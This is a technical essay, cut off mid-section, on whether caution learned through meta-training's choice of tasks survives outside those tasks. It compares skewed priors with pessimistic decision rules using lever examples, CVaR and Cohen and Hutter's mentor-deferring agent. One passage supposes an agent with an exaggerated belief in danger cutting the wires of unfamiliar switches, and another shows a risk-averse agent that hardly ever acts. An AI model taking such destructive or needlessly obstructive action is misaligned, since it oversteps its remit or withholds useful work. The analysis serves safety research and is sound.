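# Does caution learned in meta-training survive outside the training tasks?

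## How can a choice of training tasks make an agent cautious?

Meta-training teaches a neural network how to learn by training it on many tasks instead of one. The network has a memory, so within each new task it can use what it has seen so far while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The choice of training tasks determines what the finished agent expects of a task it has not yet worked out. A designer can therefore try to make an agent cautious without writing any rule about caution, by picking training tasks in which unfamiliar options mostly turn out badly. It is much less clear whether that caution carries over to kinds of task not included in training, or how long it lasts once the agent starts to see evidence.

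Caution here means choosing a safe, known option over one whose consequences are uncertain, even if that means giving up some expected reward. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a picture game. An agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them stand for the digits and give a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while the eleventh always gives 0.25. If the picture shows an ankle boot instead, the sensible choice is the eleventh action. But an ordinary network trained only on digits picked that action less than 2% of the time on pictures of clothing, because a guess is nearly always right on digits and its training had never included a picture on which guessing was a bad idea.

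### The training loop

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes meta-training as a loop of four steps. First, the training program wipes the network's memory. Second, it draws a task at random, with fixed probabilities that make up the task distribution. Third, the task produces data, and the network works through it for an episode, remembering as it goes. Fourth, the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have given better predictions, or more reward if the network acts as well as predicts.

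Because the agent's memory is wiped between episodes, only the weights carry over. Anything that holds across the tasks therefore has to end up in the weights, while details of the current task have to go into memory.

Researchers now train language models in much the same way. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model three attempts in a row at each puzzle or shopping task. The earlier attempts stayed in the model's context, the text it can read as it works, which served as its memory. The researchers call the weight updates the outer loop and the adaptation between attempts the inner loop, and they note that the model learns a strategy suited to its training tasks. The number of tasks has also grown. *Agent-World* (2026) describes language agents trained on up to 1,978 synthetic environments. Their average score across four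 test domains rose from 18.4% with none of these environments to 38.5% with all of them. A team that generates thousands of environments also determines, deliberately or not, how often an unfamiliar action does damage.

### Two levers

A toy example shows the mechanism. An agent faces two levers. One always pays 0. The other is either a good lever, which pays +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise, or a bad lever, which pays +1 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. Good and bad levers look the same. The agent watches someone else pull the unknown lever a few times, then chooses once between the two levers.

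A good lever pays 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 on average, and a bad one −0.6. If *p* is the probability that the agent gives to "good", the expected payoff of pulling is

$$0.6p - 0.6(1-p) = 1.2p - 0.6,$$

which is above zero only when *p* is above one half. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore pulls the unknown lever only if it gives "good" more than even odds.

Someone else does the watched pulls so that bold and timid agents see the same evidence. An agent that had to collect its own evidence might pull a lever it expects to lose on, just to find out, while a timid agent would never pull and so never learn. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points to a related complication in training, which is that the data a model learns from depends on the behaviour that gathers it as well as on the tasks.

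Now suppose that in the designer's training tasks only one unknown lever in ten is good. Over 1,000 episodes in which the agent watches a single pull, the expected numbers are these:

| Unknown lever | Watched pull wins | Watched pull loses |
|---|---|---|
| Good (100 episodes) | 80 | 20 |
| Bad (900 episodes) | 180 | 720 |

In the 260 episodes that open with a win, the lever is bad in 180 and good in 80, so a network that pulls it every time loses 0.6 × 100 = 60 in total, while one that takes the safe lever loses nothing. The weight updates therefore push the network towards the safe lever even after a win. They push harder after a loss, because the lever is bad in 720 of the 740 episodes that open with one.

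If the designer changes only the proportion of good levers, making it one half, then 500 of 1,000 episodes begin with a win, and the lever is good in 400 of those. Pulling after a win gains a total of 180, an average of 0.36 over those 500 episodes, so the same network with the same reward learns to pull.

After one win in the first case, the trained network acts as if the chance that the lever is good is 80/260, or about 31%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for a lever that started with a one in ten chance of being good, though nobody gave the network a probability in either case.

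### Why the task distribution acts as a prior

The reasoning applies well beyond levers. Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out the general argument in 2019, and *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified version.

Write θ for the hidden parameter of a task (here, good or bad) and *h* for the history, meaning everything the agent has seen in the episode. The network's action *a* can depend on *h* but never on θ, because the network does not see θ. Its average reward in training is then

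$$\sum_h P(h) \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, r(\theta, a),$$

where π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the network takes action *a* after history *h*, and *r*(θ, *a*) is the average payoff of that action in that task. The innermost sum averages the hidden parameter away. What remains is a separate term for each history, and the network does best if, for each history, it takes the action with the highest payoff averaged over P(θ | *h*). That quantity is the posterior, the belief about the task after the evidence. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to P(*h* | θ) × P(θ), and P(θ) is simply how often training draws the task. The training frequencies stand exactly where a statistician would write down a prior, the belief held before any evidence.

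An agent that maximises expected reward under its posterior is Bayes-optimal. The calculation is longer when the agent's own actions help produce the history, but the conclusion is the same. For networks that only predict, Genewein and colleagues similarly show that a network's average error is as low as possible only when its predictions equal those of the Bayesian mixture over training tasks.

In an example from Binz and colleagues, a biologist finds three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long. Across all species the mean length averages 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2. The three specimens average 14.3 cm, but the best estimate for the species' mean is about 13.8 cm, because most species are smaller. A network trained on many simulated species learned to make almost exactly the predictions that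 Bayes' rule gives, though no one had shown it the rule.

Researchers can recover a prior from a trained network. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own random bias. They then had the network generate long sequences from an empty start and recorded the share of heads in each. These shares were distributed much like the coin biases in training. When they first gave the network 32 flips, 5 of them heads, the shares clustered where Bayes' rule puts the posterior. They also warn that different priors can lead to identical predictions. This problem is worse with levers, because a choice gives less information about the prior than a prediction does. An agent that initially gives the lever a 10% chance of being good and one that gives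 it a 45% chance both leave it alone before they have seen a pull.

All this describes the best possible network. A real one matches it only if it is large enough to represent the Bayesian solution and training finds that solution. Both conditions seem to hold on small prediction and gambling tasks, where Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, could hardly tell the behaviour of trained networks from the optimum. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) is less encouraging about tasks in which the agent must explore for a long time and must act very differently while exploring than when it later uses what it has learned. Genewein and colleagues regard the largest language models as implicitly meta-trained on a vast, unspecified mix of text sources, and expect them to approach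 the Bayesian ideal as they improve. They also note that limited data, imperfect optimisation and unusual inputs may keep a given model from reaching it.

### What kind of caution this is

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, risk and ambiguity, using a game. A player picks one of two transparent boxes of coloured marbles, and the colour of a marble drawn at random from that box determines the payoff. If the player knows what every colour pays, the uncertainty is risk, because the probability of each payoff is known. If the player hasn't been told what a blue marble pays, the uncertainty is ambiguity, because those probabilities are unknown. Ambiguity gradually becomes risk as the player learns what blue marbles pay.

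A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards risk and ambiguity. It considers only the average payoff, and it treats an unknown lever as a gamble with the odds it learned in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues had to alter the training procedure itself to get agents that avoid risk or ambiguity. The lever agent therefore holds back because it expects to lose, not because it dislikes uncertainty, and it pulls if its estimated probability that the lever is good rises to 51%.

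This also means that the same training tasks can make an agent cautious in one world and merely sensible in another. If one unknown lever in ten is good in the world where the agent ends up, leaving the lever alone after a single win is correct and loses nothing. If half of them are good, the same choice gives up the 0.36 computed above. The agent has a cautious prior only in the second world, where it gives bad outcomes of unfamiliar options more weight than their real frequency warrants. A designer might want that anyway, because training tasks take few resources and accidents may do a lot of harm. A designer who is unsure of the real frequency can therefore make bad levers more common in training than they probably are in the world.

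### Where it could break

The support of the task distribution is the set of tasks with non-zero probability. In the example it contains two tasks, the good lever and the bad lever. A history that cannot occur in training has P(*h*) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum over histories that gives the reward, so training does not directly shape what the network does after such a history. If the agent instead faces two doors, one of which it knows to be harmless, the optimality argument does not predict what it will do. Its behaviour then depends on how networks generalise, which the Bayesian argument does not cover.

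Some tasks outside the support are closer to the training tasks. A lever that wins 95% of the time never came up in training, but it produces familiar strings of wins and losses, so the agent will handle it much like a good lever. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction. They ask when a prompt alone can steer a trained model to the best behaviour on a target task, and they can guarantee this when the target had a prior probability above zero. The guarantee can fail for "substantially" novel tasks, which need behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mix. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not novel in this sense. They concede that it may be hard to say which tasks are novel for the largest models.

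Caution can also fade on tasks well inside the support, because each win the agent observes shifts its posterior towards "good", and enough wins will carry it past one half. Statisticians call this fading of the prior's influence washout. It is usually desirable in a learner, but it becomes a problem when the designer meant the caution to last, for instance because a lever can give good rewards for a while before it does harm. An agent trained only on good and bad levers cannot account for this third kind.

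*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) proves results close to each of these points for a simplified transformer that learns to predict numbers from examples. When training mixes several types of task, the Bayesian uncertainty about which type the examples come from vanishes exponentially fast as more examples come in. When the inputs at test time differ from those in training, the bound on the network's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor loosens in proportion to the size of the shift. Neither theorem is about caution. The shift also changes only the inputs, not the types of task, so it is milder than swapping doors for levers.

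### What training may leave behind

There are two competing hypotheses about the doors. The first is that meta-training instils a general prior that unfamiliar things are dangerous. The agent has met many unknown options, most of them bad, and it treats an unknown door as another of these. The second is that meta-training instils a cautious heuristic, which links surface cues to the safe action without estimating uncertainty. Suppose the unknown lever in training was always red. A network that has learned to avoid red levers until they have won often enough earns as much reward as one that has learned to distrust the unknown, but it may not be cautious at all where there are no red levers.

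The case for a general prior rests partly on how networks behave when their training tasks are many and varied. A network trained on few tasks memorises them and acts as if no others existed. With enough tasks, it shifts to a broader prior that also covers tasks it never saw, even though memorising would still score better in training. Earlier studies found this pattern by comparing predictions, and Aswadi and colleagues reproduced it in the beliefs they read out of their networks. However, the unseen tasks were from the same family as the training tasks, such as a new coin for a network trained on coins.

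Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, went further and tested language models on whole kinds of task that they had kept out of training. They trained the models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, with three attempts at each game, then tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on both. So a learned way of adapting can carry over from one kind of task to another. This bears on caution only by analogy, because Lin and colleagues measured success. Their reward counted completed games and did not penalize failed ones, so trying things out carried little risk. If those models have a general attitude towards the unfamiliar, it is more likely a bold one. They were also built from a pretrained language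 model, whose training text presumably included material about Mastermind.

Grbic and Risi (2020) deliberately built a heuristic for caution in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*. Their agent moves around a flat area with four danger zones and must find a goal it cannot see by trial and error. A second network, which they call an instinct, can override its movements. Simulated evolution shapes the instinct across tasks, with a penalty of 10 for every step inside a danger zone. The instinct then stays frozen while the agent learns to reach each goal. The agent learns to reach new goals without entering the zones. But Grbic and Risi assume that the dangers are the same in every task, so a fixed reflex is enough, and the agent has no reason to learn the wider lesson that unknown places can be dangerous.

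Networks may also learn surface patterns when nobody intends them to. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) compared tasks built from an explicit rule with control tasks of similar statistical complexity but no rule. People did better on the tasks with the rule, while meta-trained agents did better on the controls. In a follow-up, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022), the advantage from having a rule was larger for people than for agents with seven of eight rules. Both studies are several years old, and neither involved danger or a safe option. They bear on caution only by suggesting that an agent can score well in meta-training without learning the abstract regularity its designer had in mind, such as "unfamiliar options are usually bad".

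The designer has some influence over whether the agent learns a rule about red levers or a rule about unknown options. If the unknown option is a red lever in some tasks and a blue lever, a button or a switch in others, and its position varies, a rule about red levers stops working and the agent is more likely to learn one about unknown options. But any finite set of training tasks has something in common besides the danger of the unfamiliar, and the designer may not know what it is.

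## Does it matter whether caution sits in the prior or in the decision rule?

The lever agent is cautious only in what it expects, and it chooses the action with the highest average reward. A designer could instead leave the agent's beliefs alone and give it a pessimistic decision rule. The agent would then rank its actions by a bad case among the models it finds plausible, whatever its prior. The two kinds of caution can look identical on a single choice, but they lead to different choices when the agent faces the opposite bet or has to make a plan and stick to it.

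### Four agents at the same lever

As before, a good lever wins 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, and the agent watches some pulls before it chooses once. Each win it watches multiplies the odds that the lever is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each loss divides them by 4, so the pulls affect the odds only through net wins, the number of wins minus losses.

The first agent maximises expected reward under one skewed prior. Its score for an action *a* after history *h* is

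$$Q(a) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, r(\theta, a).$$

With a prior of 10% on "good", the score for pulling starts at 1.2 × 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.48. After one net win, the odds on "good" are 4 to 9, so the agent still does not pull. After two net wins, the odds are 16 to 9, a probability of 64%, so it pulls.

The second agent subtracts a penalty for variability:

$$Q(a) = m(a) - \lambda\, v(a),$$

where *m* is the mean payoff, *v* its variance and λ the weight of the penalty. Because a pull pays either +1 or −1, its variance is 1 − *m*². A lever known to be good therefore has a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and with a weight of 1 it scores 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04. This agent refuses the good lever even after watching a million pulls. For a lever that is good with probability *p*, the variance splits into two parts:

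$$v = 0.64 + 1.44\,p(1-p).$$

Some of the uncertainty about a pull's payoff comes from the randomness of that single pull, and the rest comes from not knowing which lever it is. Evidence reduces only the uncertainty about the lever, so the caution that remains once the lever is fully known is not caused by unfamiliarity.

The agent's choice also depends on the units. If all payoffs are halved, the mean of the good lever falls to 0.3 but the variance falls to 0.16, and the agent pulls. A variance penalty can even make the agent reject a ticket that cannot lose. A ticket that pays 10 or nothing with equal chances has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20, and the agent prefers a sure 0.

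The third agent holds a whole set *C* of priors and scores each action by the least favourable one:

$$Q(a) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, r(\theta, a).$$

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions chooses as if by this rule, with some closed and convex set of priors. One condition is that a mixture of two equally good gambles is never worse than either gamble alone. Suppose the priors in the set give "good" a probability of 10% to 90%. The least favourable prior for pulling is 10%, so pulling scores −0.48. If the agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule, the lowest one stays the lowest, and the agent pulls after two net wins.

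The fourth agent comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It has a single prior over models of the world. At every step it sorts the models by their posterior probability, keeps them from the top down until they cover more than a share β of the total, and discards the rest. Then it follows the policy π that does best in the worst of the models it has kept:

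$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it keeps and *V* is the expected future reward of the policy in model ν. Take β = 0.95 and even prior odds. After one, two and three net wins the good model has 80%, 94% and 98.5% of the probability. The bad model therefore drops out after three net wins, and the score for pulling jumps from −0.6 to 0.6. With β = 0.99 it takes four.

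| Agent | Score for pulling before any evidence | Net wins before it pulls | Pulls a lever known to be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, 10% prior on "good" | −0.48 | 2 | Yes |
| Mean minus variance, weight 1, even prior | −1 | Never | No |
| Worst case over priors from 10% to 90% | −0.48 | 2 | Yes |
| Worst case over the top 95%, even prior | −0.6 | 3 | Yes |

An observer who sees only whether the agent pulls can't tell the first agent from the third. Nor can they tell the fourth from an expected-reward agent with a 5% prior. The fourth starts at even odds and pulls once they pass 19 to 1, while the expected-reward agent starts at 1 to 19 and pulls once its odds pass even, so both pull after the same number of net wins.

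### Offering the opposite bet

Suppose someone now offers the agent a bet against the unknown lever, which pays +1 if the lever loses and −1 if it wins. The agent with the 10% prior accepts because it values the bet at +0.48. It refused to pull the lever because it was fairly sure the lever was bad, and it accepts the bet for the same reason.

The agent with the set of priors refuses, because the least favourable prior for this bet is 90%, which again gives a score of −0.48. No single prior gives both bets a negative expected payoff, because the two expected payoffs always add up to zero. An agent with an even prior is indifferent and might turn down both, but not if each bet pays an extra 0.1 whatever happens. The two expected payoffs then add up to 0.2, so an agent with any single prior must accept at least one bet. The agent with the set of priors scores each bet at −0.38 and still refuses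 both.

The test goes back to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think the chance of blue is below one third. The same people would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green", which suggests they think the chance of blue is above one third. Ellsberg concluded that no probabilities fit these choices, although the choices are deliberate and orderly. People act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they believe, and which outcome is worst changes with the bet. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that if the experimenter swaps the payoffs of two colours and the agent's prior stays fixed, an agent that avoided the unknown box because of its prior should now choose it,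 whereas the people Ellsberg describes would still avoid it.

However, the agent with the variance penalty also refuses both bets, scoring each at −1, so refusing them doesn't prove that an agent dislikes ambiguity. To distinguish the variance agent from the worst-case agent, the experimenter needs a gamble with known odds, such as a fair coin that pays +1 or −1. The variance agent scores both the coin and the unknown lever at −1, while the worst-case agent scores the coin at 0 and the lever at −0.48. Similarly, in the marble game of Grau-Moya and colleagues, a risk-averse agent with a prior makes the same choices as an ambiguity-averse agent on every box with unknown payoffs, and the two differ only where all payoffs are known.

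The swap test matters for safety because a skewed prior can lead an agent to act as well as to hold back. An agent that believes unfamiliar switches mostly do damage will not press them, but it may also cut their wires. If a designer deliberately exaggerated that belief, the decision to cut the wires rests on the exaggeration too. A worst-case agent isn't confident that the switches do damage. It would count the possibility that they are useful as a reason not to cut the wires, and would tend to leave them alone.

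### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Cohen and Hutter designed their agent to avoid disasters that nobody has thought to describe. It can hand any decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor decides if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

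Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, with high probability the agent never causes such an event over its whole lifetime unless the mentor picks the action that causes it. The designers don't have to know which event they are worried about. They also prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero over time, and that in the limit the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.

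The proof of the safety theorem turns on a trap model. Take any event, and imagine a world that matches the real one exactly until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as the event has not happened, this model predicts everything just as well as the truth does. Evidence can't favour either, so the ratio of their probabilities stays where it was at the start. With a high enough β the agent always keeps the trap model, and in that model any plan that sets off the event is worth nothing from then on. The agent therefore chooses something else or calls the mentor. The probability that this works is at least

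$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where *w*<sub>E</sub> is the prior probability of the trap model. If that is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, β has to be 0.99999999.

The same idea works on the levers if we add a third kind, which wins like a good lever when other people pull it but costs the agent a large sum when the agent pulls it. If this trap lever starts out one tenth as probable as the good one, the good lever never gets more than ten elevenths of the probability, or 91%, however many wins the agent watches. An agent with β = 0.95 can then never discard the trap lever, so it never pulls.

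But an expected-reward agent with the same prior also holds back forever if the loss from the trap is more than 6, because one eleventh of the loss is then greater than ten elevenths of 0.6. So lasting caution requires a model in the prior that the available evidence can't contradict, but it doesn't require a pessimistic rule. The rule determines how much that model counts. An expected-reward agent multiplies the loss by the model's probability, while Cohen and Hutter's agent gives the model full weight if its probability is above the cut-off and none if it is below.

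All this assumes that the agent's models include the true world, and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy. In theory, Cohen and Hutter can make the first assumption nearly harmless by including every world that a computer program could simulate, but no real computer could run the resulting agent, and they offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. The safety theorem also needs the trap version of the true world to be among the agent's models. They ensure this by including all models within certain limits on time and memory, so the guarantee covers events that a program can detect within those limits. The results about the mentor hold only asymptotically, with no bound on how long the agent takes to converge.

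A meta-trained agent is in a weaker position because its models come from its training tasks, and it has learned about traps only if some of those tasks contained them. If it trained on levers and now faces two doors, all of its models may be wrong. Pessimism doesn't protect it in that case, because even the worst of its models may predict only mild harm.

Under this rule, the agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward ½. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

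### Is a worst-case rule just a prior in disguise?

A Bayesian may object that caution doesn't need a new decision rule, because an ordinary expected-reward agent given the least favourable prior will make the same choices as a cautious agent.

For one fixed decision, the objection is largely right. The 10% and 5% priors did this for the choice between pulling and not pulling. More generally, the minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that if a worst-case agent can randomise and its set of priors is closed and convex, its cautious choice also has the highest expected reward under some prior in the set. Suppose an agent is offered both bets on the lever at once, each with its bonus of 0.1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected reward of 0.1 under every prior, so even a worst-case agent will do it. An expected-reward agent with an even prior finds this choice as good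 as any other. An experimenter running the swap test should therefore offer the bets on separate occasions.

The objection also has something to it for common measures of risk. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average payoff over the worst share α of outcomes. A lever known to be good produces 20 losses and 80 wins in 100 pulls. For α = 0.5, the worst 50 outcomes are the 20 losses and 30 of the wins, which average (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. An ordinary expected value gives the same answer if the probability of a loss doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. This holds in general:

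$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi} \mathbb{E}[\xi Z], \quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

Here *Z* is the payoff and ξ is the factor by which an imagined adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome. The adversary can make bad outcomes up to 1/α times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to one.

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) extended this to an agent that doesn't know which task it is in. They showed that the adversary shifts both the prior over tasks and the chances within each task, and that the product of the shifts can't exceed 1/α. For a lever with even odds of being good and α = 0.5, the limit is a factor of 2. The adversary raises the probability that the lever is bad from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6, and the chance that a bad lever loses from 0.8 to 1, a factor of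 1.25. It also makes a good lever lose every time, so the CVaR is −1. Once the agent knows that the lever is good, the adversary can no longer shift the prior and applies the whole factor of 2 to the chance that the pull loses. Some of this caution therefore remains however much evidence the agent gathers, as with the variance penalty.

An agent's pessimism fades as it gathers data if it applies CVaR only to its uncertainty about the model and takes ordinary averages over chance outcomes. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses such agents, whose pessimism shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data.

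Caution that comes from optimising for the worst outcomes can greatly reduce the average result. Rigter and colleagues tested their method on a betting game with six rounds. The agent starts with 10 units of money, and its prior puts the average chance of winning a round at about 91%. An agent that maximised its expected reward finished with 59 units on average, but with nothing in the worst 3% of games. Their agent, which maximised the average of the worst 3%, finished with 10, which means it hardly ever bet.

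Entropic measures of risk also reweight outcomes, but by a smooth exponential factor instead of a hard limit. Grau-Moya and colleagues show how this approximates the variance penalty. The calculation multiplies each outcome's probability by *e* to the power of −λ times its value, rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and takes the average. For small λ, the result is roughly the mean minus λ times the variance. For the good lever with λ = 0.1, the chance of a win falls from 80% to 76.6%, and the average is 0.532, compared with 0.536 from the penalty formula. With λ = 1 the approximation fails, since the reweighted average is −0.30 and the penalty formula gives −0.04.

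In all these cases, though, the reweighting depends on the agent's plan. The adversary makes losses more likely if the agent pulls the lever, and wins more likely if it bets against the lever. No single set of probabilities works for every plan, so a cautious decision rule is no longer equivalent to a cautious prior once the agent has more than one decision to make.

With CVaR there can be a mismatch even when the agent is choosing a single plan. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that amounts to two rooms. The agent starts in either room with equal probability. In the first it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, and in the second it gets 10. Again let α be 0.5. If the agent plans to refuse the gamble, the worst half of its outcomes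 is all zeros, so the plan scores 0. If it plans to gamble, the worst half averages −14, so refusing is best. The worst-case reweighting for refusing puts all the weight on the first room. This reaches the reweighting limit and leaves the gamble's odds unchanged, so an agent that maximized its average under those weights would expect 40 from gambling and would take the gamble. Other reweightings within the limit do make refusing the best plan on average, but none of them also gives refusing an average of 0.

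A popular step-by-step method for maximising CVaR doesn't account for this. It lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has moved, so it gives the two rooms a value of 4, which no plan achieves. Hau and colleagues include Rigter and colleagues' planning method among those whose claim to optimality fails for this reason. The reweighting result for a fixed plan still holds.

### Plans that the agent won't carry out

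The difference between a prior and a rule is even clearer when decisions are spread over time. Suppose the agent with priors from 10% to 90% watches one pull, then may bet on the lever, bet against it or walk away. Before the pull, it considers planning to bet that the next pull will turn out like the one it watches. Two pulls match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whether the lever is good or bad, so the plan has an expected value of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 under every prior in the set. Because even the worst-case expected value is positive, the agent adopts the plan.

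If the watched pull wins, the plan calls for a bet on another win. The least favourable prior for that bet is 10%, which the win raises to 31%. The bet is then worth −0.23, so the agent declines it. If the pull loses, the least favourable prior is 90%, which the loss lowers to 69%, and the bet against the lever is also worth −0.23. The agent therefore drops its plan whichever way the pull goes. Cohen and Hutter's agent does the same with β = 0.95 and even odds, because it recomputes its policy at every step and one pull isn't enough to rule out either model.

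An expected-reward agent that updates by Bayes' rule never does this. Its preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever the agent learns next, it is at least as good now. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows that a worst-case agent has this property exactly when it updates each prior by Bayes' rule and its set of priors is rectangular. A rectangular set lets the agent combine one prior's probabilities for the next observation with other priors' probabilities for everything after it. For the lever, the set would need a member that agrees with the 10% prior after a win and with the 90% prior after a loss. With that member in the set, the plan is worth −0.23 from the beginning, so the agent never adopts it. The agent is now consistent, but it gives up a plan that was worth 0.36 under every prior it started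 with.

Epstein and Schneider find a similar problem in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of blue lies between one sixth and one half, and will learn partway through whether the ball is green. At first it prefers a bet on "blue or green", which has a known two-thirds chance of winning, to one on "red or green", whose chance could be as low as one half. If it then learns that the ball isn't green, the chance of red could be as low as 0.4 and the chance of blue as low as 0.33, so it wants to switch. If the ball is green, both bets win and it doesn't mind switching. An agent that doesn't foresee this could pay a small fee to exchange "red or green" for "blue or green", then another to switch back. Enlarging the set of priors until it is rectangular removes the inconsistency, but it also reverses the initial preference for "blue or green", which made Ellsberg's example interesting.

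They keep both ideas despite this. A rectangular set is easy to justify when an agent's uncertainty is naturally about the next step, as it is in many settings, such as a price that rises or falls each day with unknown odds. They also note that robust control, a related method that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics, is consistent only in comparisons with one fixed plan. Consistency limits caution in other ways too. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that under standard assumptions a consistent agent's dislike of ambiguity can't depend on how well off it is, so adding a fixed amount to all its payoffs leaves it just as cautious as before.

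A designer can't get the same caution from the prior as from the decision rule, and ordinary meta-training shapes only the prior. In the ideal case it produces an agent with a single prior, and no mix of training tasks, however unfavorable, will make that agent refuse both of the sweetened bets. Grau-Moya and colleagues made their agents risk-averse by making the outcomes that an agent values most less frequent in training. But a worst-case rule wouldn't by itself make the caution last longer. The agent with priors from 10% to 90% pulls after the same two net wins as the agent with the 10% prior. To hold out longer, it would need a lower prior in its set, or a trap that it can't rule out by watching.

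## How fast does a cautious prior wash out as evidence comes in?

On the two levers, a cautious prior washes out quickly, because every net win quadruples the odds that the lever is good. If *q* is the proportion of good levers in training, then after *k* net wins

$$\text{odds of "good"} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times 4^k,$$

and the agent pulls once the odds pass even. With one good lever in ten that takes two net wins, as before, and with one in a hundred it takes four. A designer who makes good levers ten times rarer therefore gets only two more net wins of caution.

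For the agent to hold out until the tenth net win, nine net wins must not be enough to persuade it. The starting odds that a lever is good must then be below 1 to 4⁹, so good levers must be rarer than about one in 262,000.

| Net wins before the agent pulls | Good levers must be rarer than | Average number of pulls a good lever needs to get there | Chance that a bad lever ever gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
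| 2 | 1 in 5 | 3.3 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 1 in 65 | 6.7 | 1 in 256 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,025 | 10 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 10 | 1 in 262,145 | 16.7 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The third column shows that the delay is short, with even the most extreme prior in the table lasting only about 17 pulls of a good lever. In return, the designer gets protection against bad levers that have a lucky run, as the last column shows.

The delay is roughly the logarithm of the odds against "good", divided by the average evidence in one pull. A modest drop in the evidence per pull can therefore prolong caution as much as a large drop in the prior. If good levers won 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, each win would multiply the odds by only 1.5. An agent that starts at 1 to 9 would then need six net wins, which a good lever takes 30 pulls to produce on average.

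### When good levers drop out of training

A prior of one in 262,000 is hard to train into a network. A run of a million episodes would contain about four good levers. If the episodes are long enough, about one bad lever would also reach ten net wins by luck, so the network would see about five histories that should change its decision. Over the whole run, the ideal agent would earn only about 1.7 more reward than an agent that never pulls, which is a very weak training signal.

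With 100,000 episodes, there is a 68% chance that training contains no good lever. In that case, good levers are outside the support of the training data, and a network that never pulls, whatever it sees, scores as well as any other. A trained network's caution might last forever or collapse after three wins, since training doesn't reward one over the other. A designer who skews the task distribution to make caution last can therefore rule out a task they only meant to make improbable.

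Raising the stakes can make the agent more cautious without removing good levers from training. If pulling a bad lever loses the agent 6 on average instead of 0.6, while the watched wins and losses stay the same, the agent needs odds of 10 to 1 that a lever is good before it pulls. With one good lever in ten, that takes four net wins instead of two. But the number of net wins needed again grows only logarithmically, so requiring ten would take an average loss of about 17,500. Rewards that differ so much in size are likely to cause training problems.

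### Merging of opinions

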